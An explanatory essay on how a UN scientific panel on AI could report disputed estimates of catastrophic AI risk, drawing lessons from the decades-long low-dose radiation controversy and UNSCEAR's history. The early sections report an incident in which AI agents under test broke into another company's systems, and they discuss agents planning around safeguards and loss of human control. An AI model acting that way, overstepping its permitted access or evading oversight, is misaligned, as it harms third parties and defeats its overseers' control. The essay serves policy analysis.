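# How an international scientific panel should report contested extreme AI risk estimates

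## What an AI risk panel does and what an extreme risk estimate is

An AI risk panel is a group of experts whom governments appoint to review the research on artificial intelligence and report which conclusions it supports. The panel with the widest membership is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly created in August 2025. Researchers agree on a fair amount about what current AI systems can do, but they disagree widely about how likely such systems are to cause a catastrophe. A panel that writes for every government has to describe that disagreement.

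An AI risk panel produces a scientific assessment. Its members collect the existing studies, judge how good they are, and write down what follows from them and what they leave unanswered, without running experiments of their own. Policy advice goes further by recommending what a government should do. The UN has had one body for assessment and another for policy advice. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the assessment panel, the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI was a temporary group that gave policy advice from 2023 to 2024. One of its proposals was a standing panel that would only assess.

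A panel can define the difference between assessing and advising more easily than it can avoid giving advice. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called agentic AI (systems that plan and act on their own, using software tools) "a step change that demands action", and elsewhere it named the "most urgent governance shift required". Both statements are effectively recommendations, but they appear among findings about benchmark scores and energy use.

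### The UN panel

The panel's founding text is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025). It provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. The Secretary-General nominated 40, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that the United States and Paraguay voted no, while Russia, China and European countries voted yes. Two of the 40 members are from the United States, though. In March the members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won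 the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and it may add thematic briefs on issues it considers pressing. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting. The panel has published two documents so far. The preliminary report came out in July 2026, four months after the panel's first meeting. The first thematic brief came out in September and covered an incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next annual report will inform the May 2027 Dialogue, according to the page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. The panel's findings do not need approval from the UN secretariat or any government. Governments argued over this arrangement when they negotiated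 the resolution.

The panel describes its mandate as "to document scientific evidence, consensus and disagreements", while "remaining policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". In its resolution, the Assembly did not mention disagreements and asked only for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The panel therefore gave itself the duty to record disagreement, and nobody has told it how. In the preliminary report, the members said that the text represents "a broad consensus" and that no member need endorse every point, but they did not explain what happens to a point on which there is no consensus. A commentary in Tech Policy Press criticised that omission, fairly, since the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements.

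Because the panel's job is to synthesize existing research, it can report probabilities that other people have published. The Assembly left open whether the panel could also poll its own 40 members or whether that would count as new research.

Three older bodies are the natural comparisons:

- The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest relative. It goes back to the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and the UK commissioned Bengio to chair it, as the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice records. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a year later. Since Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel cites this report often, agreement between the two counts for less than agreement between strangers would.
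- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate research since 1988, in cycles that now take six to seven years. Governments help to define its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, while the scientists keep charge of judging the evidence, as Tony Oweke explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026).
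- The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) dates from 1955, when fallout from nuclear tests had become a diplomatic problem. Its scientists assess how much radiation people receive and what harm it does, and they leave safety limits to others. They have reported ever since without anyone settling how much harm very small doses cause.

### What the military exclusion removes

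The panel may not deal with military AI, a limit that grew as diplomats drafted the resolution. In the UN's second revised draft (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments first decided to have a panel. In the UN's third revision (2025), the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. By the UN's fourth revision (2025), negotiators had extended the limit to the panel's own activities, and the Assembly adopted nearly that wording.

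The panel applies the limit strictly. In its July report, it excluded autonomous weapons and all other military applications. It also excluded any misuse of chemical and biological technology that involves the military domain, so it covers only misuse of that technology by private actors.

For an estimate of extreme risk this is a large hole. Several of the ways in which AI might kill millions of people run through armed forces: a false alarm in a nuclear warning system, say, or a state weapons programme that uses AI to design a pathogen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that civilian routes carry a 2% chance of catastrophe over some period and military routes carry 3%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is the sum minus the overlap:

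P(civilian or military) = P(civilian) + P(military) − P(both)

The total therefore lies between 3%, if every civilian catastrophe comes with a military one, and 5%, if the two never coincide. The panel could publish only the 2% estimate for civilian catastrophes. A journalist who compared that figure with a survey in which researchers gave 5% for "AI catastrophe" would be reporting a disagreement that might not exist.

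The boundary between military and non-military risk is also unclear. An AI agent that escapes from a company's test environment into a defence network falls on both sides. The panel seems aware of this difficulty, since it suggested in the press release for its September brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Any total the panel gives will need to be labelled "non-military", and the label will need to stay with the total when it is quoted.

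### What an estimate contains

An extreme risk is a possible outcome so harmful that it matters even at a low probability. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 100 million deaths averages out to 100,000 deaths, which is more than a certain 50,000. Not everyone accepts averages as the right way to compare risks, but the arithmetic shows why people refuse to treat small chances as zero. In AI, the usual examples are mass death and a lasting loss of human control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as people no longer being able to count on steering, limiting or shutting down an AI system that acts on its own. That definition covers brief losses of control as well as permanent ones, so anyone estimating the extreme risk has to specify how severe and how lasting the loss must be.

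A tail estimate describes the unlikely, most harmful end of the range of possible outcomes, for example: "There is a 1% chance that AI-assisted attacks kill more than a million people in the next ten years." "Such attacks will most likely kill fewer than a hundred" describes the middle of the same range. Both statements can be true, so the second does not refute the first. A tail estimate also names an outcome and a period, because a claim like "a 1% chance of disaster" is too vague to be right or wrong.

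Likelihood is how probable an outcome is. Confidence is how strong the evidence for that judgment is and how much agreement there is on it. For example, one coin might have landed heads in about half of 10,000 tosses, while another is an untested coin from a stranger. Most people would give both the same likelihood of heads on the next toss, 50%, but they would have much more confidence in the first judgment.

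The difference between the coins hardly matters for a single toss, but it matters a great deal for an extreme result such as 100 heads in a row. The tested coin has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of producing that result. If there is even a one in a million chance that the stranger's coin has two heads, its chance is at least one in a million, some 24 orders of magnitude higher. A doubt too small to affect an ordinary bet can therefore largely determine the probability of an extreme outcome. If a panel reports a low likelihood for a catastrophe without saying how confident it is in the model behind that estimate, it omits the more important information.

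Under deep uncertainty, experts do not agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. With the stranger's coin, they at least agree on how a coin works. Suppose one researcher treats advanced AI agents as dangerous machinery and estimates the risk from accident records, as one might for aircraft. A colleague replies that accident records say little about systems that can understand a safeguard and plan around it. In September, the panel left open whether today's safeguards will work against such agents. The two researchers could study the same incident reports and still give estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

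### Facts, models and caution

When experts give different numbers for an extreme risk, they may disagree about what has happened, how the world works, or how careful to be. These disagreements are easy to confuse because any of them can lead experts to give different percentages.

A disagreement about facts is one that better records could settle. In its preliminary report, the panel describes a presidential election in which test accounts on a social media platform reportedly saw content for one candidate several times more often than content for a rival. The platform disputes this, but someone with access to its logs could probably find out who is right.

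Disagreements about models persist even when everyone has the same records. For example, the panel collected forecasts of AI's economic effects that differ by an order of magnitude. At the low end, AI adds less than 1% over ten years to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Middling forecasts put gross domestic product 5% to 7% higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply. Part of the spread is only apparent, because productivity and gross domestic product are different quantities. Much of the rest comes from different assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI and whether new kinds of work appear.

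The panel also cites a large survey with a better design, which asked economists, AI researchers and forecasters for conditional estimates. A conditional estimate is stated together with the assumption it depends on, in this case a scenario for how fast AI improves. The economists' median forecast for productivity growth in 2030 was 1.2% a year, and between 1.9% and 2.0% if AI progress was rapid. But the headline forecasts alone would not have shown that most of the disagreement was within each scenario, among people who assumed the same technology and still expected different effects on the economy.

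The Hugging Face incident produced a dispute of the same type within weeks. Neither side denies that the agents got into another company's systems. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026) treats the incident as a warning about capable agents that pursue goals in conflict with human intentions. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) treats it mainly as a failure of corporate oversight and argues that the panel has presented a company's misconduct as a technical mystery. The explanation affects the forecast. If lax oversight was the cause, stricter liability might make a repeat unlikely, but the danger could grow as agents improve if the training methods produce such goals. Both causes can be real, and the panel itself noted that basic security practices had been overlooked.

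People can agree on every number and still disagree about how cautious to be. Two ministers may both accept an estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, yet one will want to license AI developers while the other thinks licensing is too burdensome. A panel that does not prescribe policy has to leave that decision to them. Some caution still enters the science through the choice of default assumption. In September, the panel declined to put a probability on severe loss of control, and it also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. I think most scientists would call the second refusal simple logic, but a government that wants proof of danger before it acts will notice that it shifts the burden of proof.

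All of this makes extreme risk estimates hard for the panel to report. If half of its 40 members put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1% and the other half at 10%, the average is 5.05%, a number that none of them believes but that readers will take for a finding. A bare range of "0.1% to 10%" is accurate but nearly useless. The range would be the same if 39 members chose 0.1% and one chose 10%, and readers couldn't tell whether the members differed over evidence, models or what counts as a catastrophe. Leaving out a probability also misleads readers, because a minister who finds none in the report will assume one, often zero or else whatever figure a company or campaigner published last.

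## The dispute over radiation harm at low doses

Panels of radiation scientists have been divided for about seventy years over the effects of small doses of ionizing radiation (radiation energetic enough to damage DNA). They agree that large doses cause cancer, and they agree fairly well on how much. New data have never settled the dispute over small doses, mostly because a study that could do so would have to be impossibly large.

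The gray (Gy) measures the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue, and the sievert (Sv) adjusts that figure for how harmful the type of radiation is. For X-rays and gamma rays, one gray counts as one sievert. People receive roughly 2 to 3 millisieverts (mSv) a year from natural sources, and a CT scan of the abdomen adds about 10. "Low dose" usually means less than 100 mSv.

### Measuring the risk at high doses

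Most of the evidence comes from the Life Span Study of atomic-bomb survivors in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025) describes the study's methods. Researchers found survivors through Japan's 1950 census and added a comparison group of people who had been out of the cities when the bombs fell, for a cohort of 120,321 people. They estimated each survivor's dose from the person's location, the hills and walls that shielded them, and whether they were standing or sitting. They have tracked deaths and cancers ever since and have lost contact with only 0.07% of the group.

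At higher doses, the risk of solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and lymph) clearly rises with dose, roughly in a straight line. Brenner, Preston and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Comparison of All Solid Cancer Mortality and Incidence Dose-Response* that a dose of 1 Gy raises deaths from these cancers by about 44%.

About 80% of the survivors in the cohort received less than 100 mGy, and only 2% received 1 Gy or more. Much of the information comes from the heavily exposed minority, because the excess cancer risk is plain only in that group. Estimating the risk of 10 mSv requires extending the dose-response curve down to doses at which survivors' cancer rates look much like everyone else's.

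### Four ways to extend the curve

Epidemiologists express the added danger as an excess relative risk (ERR), the proportional increase over the risk people run anyway. An ERR of 0.5 means half as many cancers again. In the linear no-threshold model (LNT), the ERR is a constant slope β times the dose D:

ERR = β × D

If β is 0.5 per gray, a dose of 1 Gy raises the risk by 50%, 100 mGy by 5%, and 10 mGy by 0.5%. The added risk falls in proportion to the dose and is zero only at zero dose.

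A linear-quadratic model adds a term in the square of the dose:

ERR = αD + γD²

The squared term contributes much of the risk at high doses but very little at low ones. With invented values of 0.2 for α and 0.3 for γ, a dose of 1 Gy gives an ERR of 0.5, the same as the straight line. A dose of 10 mGy gives about 0.002, compared with 0.005 on the straight line. Someone with good data only around 1 Gy could not tell the two curves apart, even though their estimates at 10 mGy differ by more than a factor of two. Leukaemia among the survivors has followed a linear-quadratic curve.

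In a threshold model, doses up to some level T do nothing:

ERR = 0 if D ≤ T, and ERR = β(D − T) if D > T

Some radiation injuries, such as burns, occur only above a threshold dose, and a chest X-ray is well below it. It is harder to tell whether cancer has a threshold, because it appears at random, years after exposure, and a doctor usually cannot distinguish a tumour caused by radiation from one that would have grown anyway.

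The last of the four, hormesis, makes the ERR negative at low doses. Its supporters argue that a small dose protects because the slight damage it causes switches on repair mechanisms, which also repair damage from other causes.

As a shortcut, radiation agencies keep the straight line but divide its slope at low doses by a constant, usually 1.5 or 2, to allow for the possibility that a dose does less harm when it is small or spread over years. They call this constant the dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor.

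### What 10 millisieverts does to 100,000 people

Suppose 100,000 people receive 10 mSv each. Their collective dose is 100,000 × 0.01 Sv, or 1,000 person-sieverts. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), the independent body whose recommendations most countries follow, uses a round figure of 5% for the risk of fatal cancer per sievert.

| Model | Calculation | Extra cancer deaths |
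|---|---|---|
| LNT | 1,000 person-Sv × 5% | 50 |
| Linear, with the slope halved at low doses | 1,000 person-Sv × 2.5% | 25 |
| Threshold at 100 mSv | every dose is below the threshold | 0 |
| Hormesis | added risk is negative | fewer than 0 |

The ICRP's 5% already includes a halving for low doses, so the second row shows that figure halved again, as an illustration.

A study trying to find out which row is right would have to account for the cancer deaths that would occur without any extra radiation. About 20% of Americans will die of a solid cancer, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, which takes the figure from BEIR VII, the US National Academies' 2006 report on low-dose radiation. That is around 20,000 of the 100,000 people, and blood cancers would add to the total. The number of solid cancer deaths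 would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 126 deaths.

The investigators would not know the true baseline either, so they would have to compare the group with 100,000 similar people who had not received the dose. That group's total varies too, and the standard deviation of the difference between the groups is about 179 deaths. The comparison therefore could not reliably detect a true excess of 50 deaths or distinguish it from an excess of 25.

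Investigators would need about 10 million people in each group, all followed until death, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 50 extra deaths per 100,000 at the usual standard of statistical significance. To distinguish 50 extra deaths from 25, they would need about 40 million in each group. The required group size is inversely proportional to the square of the dose, so about 100,000 people per group are enough at 100 mSv, and about 1,000 at 1 Sv.

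Even 10 million people would not be enough if the groups differed in some other way. If the exposed group smoked slightly more, and this raised its ordinary cancer death rate by a quarter of one percent, it would have 20,050 deaths per 100,000 instead of 20,000. Those 50 extra deaths would equal the entire effect that LNT predicts. A larger study reduces chance error but not this kind of bias.

No study has shown harm from 10 mSv in a population like this one, but that tells a reader almost nothing about whether the harm exists, because no study could have detected it. The estimate of 50 deaths needs just as much care because it is conditional on a model. A headline that gives the number without the model presents a result that rests on an assumption as a count of actual deaths.

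### Evidence from survivors and nuclear workers

The survivor data become sparse below about 100 mGy, and analysts have not agreed on the lowest dose at which the data show harm. *Comparing dose response of cancer incidence in Sweden* (2025), a study of the Chernobyl fallout, lists the attempts to find that dose. One early analysis found a statistically significant excess of solid cancers below 100 mSv. A later one, with more years of data, found a significant excess only from 125 mGy upwards in women and none below 300 mGy in men.

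The shape of the dose-response curve has also become less certain. Brenner and colleagues followed up an analysis in which cancer incidence curved upwards with dose in men but rose in a straight line in women. An upward curve would mean that small doses are less dangerous than the straight line implies. But Kamiya and colleagues suggest that the curve may come from combining many cancers that each respond differently to radiation. There is also no obvious reason why men's cells would follow a different dose-response curve from women's. The study should produce more data, because 21% of the cohort was still alive at the end of 2020, and two-thirds of those people had been ten or younger when the bombs fell.

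The survivors also received their doses within seconds, whereas nuclear workers receive theirs over a career. INWORKS, the International Nuclear Workers Study, was set up to study these workers directly. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, used badge readings and death records for 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States. Of these workers, 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancer. The average dose among exposed workers was about 21 mGy.

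The researchers fitted the linear formula and got a slope of 0.52 per Gy, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.77. For the average exposed worker that means a rise of about 1% in the rate of death from solid cancer. They then repeated the calculation using only the data from lower doses:

| Cumulative dose | Slope per Gy | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full range | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
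| 0–400 mGy | 0.63 | 0.34 to 0.92 |
| 0–200 mGy | 0.97 | 0.55 to 1.39 |
| 0–100 mGy | 1.12 | 0.45 to 1.80 |
| 0–50 mGy | 1.38 | 0.20 to 2.60 |
| 0–20 mGy | 1.30 | −1.33 to 4.06 |

These results count against a threshold at 100 mSv, because the slope is clearly above zero in workers who never reached that dose. They don't support a reduced slope at low doses either. If anything, the slope gets steeper as the dose falls, and a slope twice as steep would raise the 50 deaths in the worked example to 100. In the bottom row, which includes 10 mSv, the interval runs from a strong protective effect to nearly eight times the full-range slope, so even with more than 300,000 workers, INWORKS cannot give a useful estimate at doses that low.

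The study has no individual smoking histories, a weakness that matters for an effect of this size. Richardson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without lung cancer, and the slope fell only slightly, to 0.46. They also looked at chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes and low-dose radiation is not known to cause. If the workers with higher doses had smoked more, deaths from this disease should have risen with dose. The estimated slope was small (0.12), but its interval runs from −0.43 to 0.68, so the check cannot exclude a rise as steep as the one for cancer. The result for cancers other than lung is better evidence that smoking does not explain the cancer slope.

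The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *INWORKS* also says that the study may overstate the risk because it leaves out radiation from material the workers inhaled or swallowed. If that were the main source of error, the slope should be steepest among workers with known or suspected internal contamination, but it was 0.21 for them and 0.82 for everyone else.

The slope also varies with the year of hiring, which is harder to explain. It was 0.20 for workers hired before 1958, with an interval that included zero, and 1.44 for those hired from 1965 on. Richard Wakeford, a British radiation epidemiologist, called the results "disappointingly difficult" to interpret for reasons of this kind. Richardson, Laurier and colleagues (2025), in *Worker studies and their interpretation*, replied that groups hired in different decades are not random samples of the same workforce, so nobody should expect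 their slopes to match. They doubted that poor early badges explained the gap, because wrong doses should also have made the slope for leukaemia vary with hiring date, and it hardly did. They favour the explanation that radiation adds proportionally less cancer in generations that smoked heavily, and are still investigating it.

The reply addresses the logic of the complaint but leaves a sevenfold difference without a confirmed cause. That difference is larger than the one between LNT and a halved slope. The average over all workers is a fair description of these workers, but how well it describes anyone else depends on why the early and late groups differed.

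Other worker studies also show how easily a result can change. *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea* reports that INWORKS's predecessor pooled 407,391 workers from 15 countries and found a slope of 0.97 per Sv for all cancers. The result was no longer significant once the researchers removed the Canadian workers, whose dose records were doubtful. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018) found a slope of 0.28 per Sv among 167,003 workers in Britain, many of whom are also in INWORKS. At the Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak, where doses were much higher and harder to reconstruct, the slope was three to four times lower than in INWORKS.

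The evidence for hormesis is weaker. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* (2018) reports that regions with high natural radiation often have less cancer, but that these regions also tend to lie at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. It also describes a report of low cancer mortality around Misasa, a Japanese spa famous for its radon. When researchers later divided the residents by the radon level in their houses, they found no difference between the groups.

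In 2018 the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), which advises on radiation under a charter from Congress, tried to assess the whole literature in its Commentary 27. Its reviewers judged the dose estimates, epidemiology and statistics of 29 studies or groups of studies, and graded how strongly each supported LNT. Support was strong in 5, moderate in 6 and weak to moderate in 9. Another 5 gave no support, and 4 were inconclusive. The council concluded that no other model was more practical or prudent for radiation protection. Twenty of the 29 gave at least some support to LNT, but the grades measure agreement with a straight line, and many of the same studies would fit a slightly curved line about as well.

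### The French Academies and BEIR VII

In 2005 two groups of scientists read largely the same evidence on radiation harm at low doses and came to opposite judgments. The French Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Medicine published a joint report in March, prepared under the cancer specialist Maurice Tubiana. The US National Academies' committee on the Biological Effects of Ionizing Radiation (BEIR VII) released its report three months later and published the final version in 2006. An earlier BEIR committee had split over the same question in 1980.

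The French group doubted that the linear no-threshold (LNT) model was valid below 100 mSv, and especially below 10 mSv. BEIR VII found the evidence consistent with the model. It estimated that if 100 people each received 100 mSv, about one would get cancer from the radiation and about 42 would get cancer from other causes.

Both groups used the survivor study but knew that it could not settle what happens at a few millisieverts, so they turned to biology. The argument for a straight line is that radiation arrives in separate tracks, and at a low enough dose most cells receive one track or none. Halving the dose then halves the number of cells hit but does not reduce the damage in each of them. If a single track can occasionally cause a break that the cell repairs wrongly, and if that mistake can occasionally lead to cancer, the risk is proportional to the dose even at the lowest doses. Conversely,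 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff said in 2012, a threshold would require either DNA repair that never failed at low doses or tracks that could do no harm on their own.

The French academies disputed the step from damage to cancer, where LNT assumes that each track has the same chance of starting a cancer whether the dose is large or small. They argued that cells defend themselves better when damage is rare, by repairing it more accurately or by dying before they can multiply. They also cited animal experiments, about 40% of which had shown fewer cancers than normal after low doses. The BEIR VII committee accepted that these defences exist, but not that together they produce a threshold, and it considered the assumption of a net health benefit from low doses unwarranted.

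The dispute depends on whether the body's defences work better against a few radiation tracks than against many, and by how much. Cell experiments can show a defence switching on, but they cannot easily show how it affects a person's chance of cancer thirty years later. Studies since 2005 have favoured the American side for doses between 50 and 100 mSv, where INWORKS found an effect in workers whose doses the French group would have considered low. These studies have done little to resolve the French group's doubts about doses under 10 mSv.

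### A scientific claim and a cautious rule

The dispute is complicated by the use of "LNT" for both a scientific claim and a rule for regulators. The claim is that every extra millisievert, including the first, adds the same amount of cancer risk. The rule is to act as though the claim were true until regulators have something better. A regulator can follow the rule without believing the claim. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did roughly this in 1991, when it wrote that nobody had firmly established effects at very low doses and adopted LNT as a matter of policy. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission calls the model a conservative approach to uncertainty. Even the French academies allowed that it could be a practical tool for setting rules above 10 mSv.

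If researchers proved that the risk per unit of dose is halved at low doses, the linear no-threshold (LNT) model would be false as a scientific claim, but it might still be a sensible rule for radiation protection. Even if they proved that LNT was exactly right, a hospital would not know how much to spend on avoiding one millisievert.

Whether the rule is cautious depends on its use. It is cautious for setting a dose limit, where overestimating the risk only adds protection. But when people choose between a nuclear plant and a coal plant, or between a CT scan and no scan, overestimating the radiation risk pushes them towards the alternative, which has its own dangers. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the ICRP warned in 1977 that anyone comparing alternatives should remember that the true risk at low doses may be lower than a deliberately cautious assumption implies. The 50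 deaths in the worked example can be counted as a forecast only if the rule is true at low doses, and adopting it as a precaution is not evidence that it is.

### The US regulator after 2021

In February 2015 the NRC received three petitions to drop LNT. The petitioners argued that low doses are good for people, an effect called hormesis, and wanted to double the limit for workers from 50 to 100 mSv a year, raise the limit for the public from 1 mSv to the same level, and abolish the lower limits for pregnant women and children. The NRC denied the petitions in August 2021. It found no compelling evidence that hormesis could serve as a basis for protection rules, and noted that none of the authoritative advisory bodies supported using it that way.

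Four years later, on 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which aims to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050. The order told the NRC to reconsider both LNT and the "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) principle, which requires operators to keep reducing doses even when they are already under the legal limit. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order criticised the current model as lacking "sound scientific basis". It also told the NRC to consider "determinate" limits, which would treat a dose below a fixed line as safe and one above it as unsafe.

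Other parts of the government acted before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* describes a report from Idaho National Laboratory that urged ending ALARA and raising dose limits. The Department of Energy also removed ALARA from its own rules. In a February 2026 letter, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) told state radiation officials that its rulemaking was now subject to executive branch regulatory review, which had changed how and when it could consult them.

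The NRC kept the linear model in the proposal it published on 1 July 2026. It said that advances in biology complicate the straight line, but that nobody has a replacement with enough scientific support for regulators to use. It rejected determinate limits for cancer because no scientific consensus supports a threshold. It also cited a 2020 review's conclusion that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv. A regulator that set the annual limit for workers below such a threshold would have to cut the present 50 mSv by more than four-fifths, which would tighten rules that some people hope a threshold would loosen.

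The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to drop ALARA, the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". It argued that operators and inspectors had come to treat any possible reduction in dose as compulsory, whether or not it was reasonable. A "graded approach" would replace ALARA, with fixed dose levels that trigger specified precautions. The NRC described this as keeping the linear no-threshold (LNT) model while moving away from its "emphasis on the lack of a threshold". That is hard to follow scientifically, since a straight line through zero has no threshold whether or not anyone emphasises it. The proposal still makes sense as policy, because the NRC would accept that very small doses may carry a very small risk and stop requiring people to reduce it.

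The saving is modest, at about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry according to the NRC's draft analysis, although the NRC could not quantify every benefit. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reported for the Associated Press that NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the standards for workers and the public would not change. The standard limits would stay the same, but the proposal would let workers exceed some annual limits if their doses stayed within a multi-year cap, and would let operators apply for higher public limits case by case.

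McDermott also reported the NRC's view that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. That is hard to reconcile with the model the NRC has just kept. At 5% per sievert, a year at the workers' limit of 50 mSv carries a 1-in-400 chance of a fatal cancer, and INWORKS found the association among people who had received no more than 50 mSv over their whole careers. Most workers receive far less than the limit in a year, but without ALARA, how far their usual doses stay below it would depend more on the new trigger levels and each company's habits.

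The responses did not divide neatly between supporters and opponents of nuclear power. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) accused the NRC of giving in to political pressure on protection, but noted that the agency had still confirmed the science behind LNT. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, also supported keeping LNT but raised concerns about other parts of the rule, according to its summary by McGuire. The America First Policy Institute wanted the NRC to commission a new scientific assessment of LNT with a fixed deadline.

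The public had until 31 August 2026 to comment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules*. The American Institute of Physics reported that officials planned to issue final rules in November.

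## How UNSCEAR reported what its members could not settle

UNSCEAR began writing about the effects of small radiation doses when hardly anyone had data on them, and its readers included the governments that were testing nuclear bombs. Its members have since changed how they handle this unsettled question several times.

### Governments, delegates and drafters

UNSCEAR grew out of an international controversy over what nuclear tests did to people's health (Herran 2013, *From unscare to UNSCEAR*). In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, declared its fallout "far below the levels which could be harmful". Reassurances like this one pushed scientists, including some who had worked closely with the commission, to challenge its authority (Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager 2025, *Nuclear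 Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation*).

The United States proposed the committee, and the General Assembly created it in December 1955. India and the Soviet Union wanted more neutral and communist members, mainland China among them. They accepted a compromise that brought in Argentina, Belgium, Egypt and Mexico, which made 15 states in all. The Assembly asked the committee to collect and evaluate data on radiation levels and effects, but gave it no power to set safety limits or to make recommendations about nuclear tests. The first full session ran from 14 to 23 March 1956, according to the IAEA's *UNSCEAR*. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and sets safety standards for it.)

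UNSCEAR's members are states. Each government appoints a scientist to represent it, usually with several advisers, whereas the 40 members of the UN's AI panel serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly added five states to UNSCEAR in 1973 and invited China to join in 1986. UNSCEAR now has 31 member states.

UNSCEAR (1994) described how it produces a report. A small secretariat prepares working papers with the help of consultants whom the Secretary-General appoints. The consultants first review the published research and the data that governments send in. The national delegations then work through the papers at their annual sessions. This can take years, and the 1994 report passed through six sessions. Representatives of the IAEA, the World Health Organization (WHO), the ICRP and three other organisations join the discussion. The delegates normally amend a text until all of them can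 accept it.

UNSCEAR sends the General Assembly a short report, and the United Nations publishes the long scientific annexes separately. In 1994 the committee warned the Assembly that it separated the two only for convenience, since its conclusions rest on the data in the annexes. But most of the conflicting studies are in the annexes, and a diplomat is unlikely to read several hundred pages of epidemiology.

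### The 1958 estimates

The first report covered radiation from natural sources, medicine, work and fallout. In the Assembly debate of December 1958, India's delegate said that a few countries had supplied most of the data and that these were "grossly inadequate" for working out world averages (United Nations, 1958). He also valued the final chapter as the first attempt in an international document to estimate the harm from different radiation sources.

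Governments most wanted to know how many people the tests would harm, and the answer depended on the dose-response model. An annex to the report estimated the number of cases per year. The United Nations' *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958), a working paper by experts from the committee and the UN secretariat, also calculated totals over all future years. The experts finished it just before the June 1958 session, too late for the full committee to study it. The committee never formally accepted it but decided to release it with the report because other scientists would find it useful.

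For leukaemia, the experts worked under two alternative assumptions, one that harm is proportional to dose with no threshold, and the other that a threshold exists. The main concern was strontium-90, a fallout product that the body treats like calcium. It settles in bone and irradiates the marrow. Estimating the dose from a bomb took 16 steps, including how fast the stratosphere releases the material, how rain and soil pass it into food, and how long bone retains it. Several steps were assumptions that nobody could check at the time.

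Without a threshold, the rest is multiplication. Suppose that tests go on at the average pace of 1954 to 1958 and that everyone gets their calcium from milk. One year of tests then gives each person a marrow dose of about 0.12 mSv, spread over decades. The experts assumed a world population of 3 billion:

0.00012 Sv × 3 billion people = 360,000 person-sieverts

The experts estimated 820 cases of leukaemia, which implies a risk of about 0.23% per sievert. People who live on rice take in about six times as much strontium from the same fallout, so there would be about six times as many cases if everyone lived on rice. The experts repeated the calculation for a slower pace of testing that would hold fallout at its 1958 rate, and for natural radiation.

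| Diet assumed for the whole world | One year of tests, slower pace | One year of tests, 1954–58 pace | One year of natural radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 365 | 820 | 6,800 |
| Rice | 2,190 | 4,920 | 6,800 |

Under the threshold assumption, the experts gave no number of cases. They could only estimate the marrow dose a person might accumulate over 70 years, for readers to compare with whatever the threshold turned out to be. If tests stopped at the end of 1958, the highest average dose would be 0.8 mSv for milk drinkers and 5 mSv for rice eaters. If tests never stopped, it would rise to 11 mSv and 68 mSv. Strontium also settles unevenly in bone, so the relevant dose could be ten times the average. The experts added that far fewer people would be injured than would pass the threshold.

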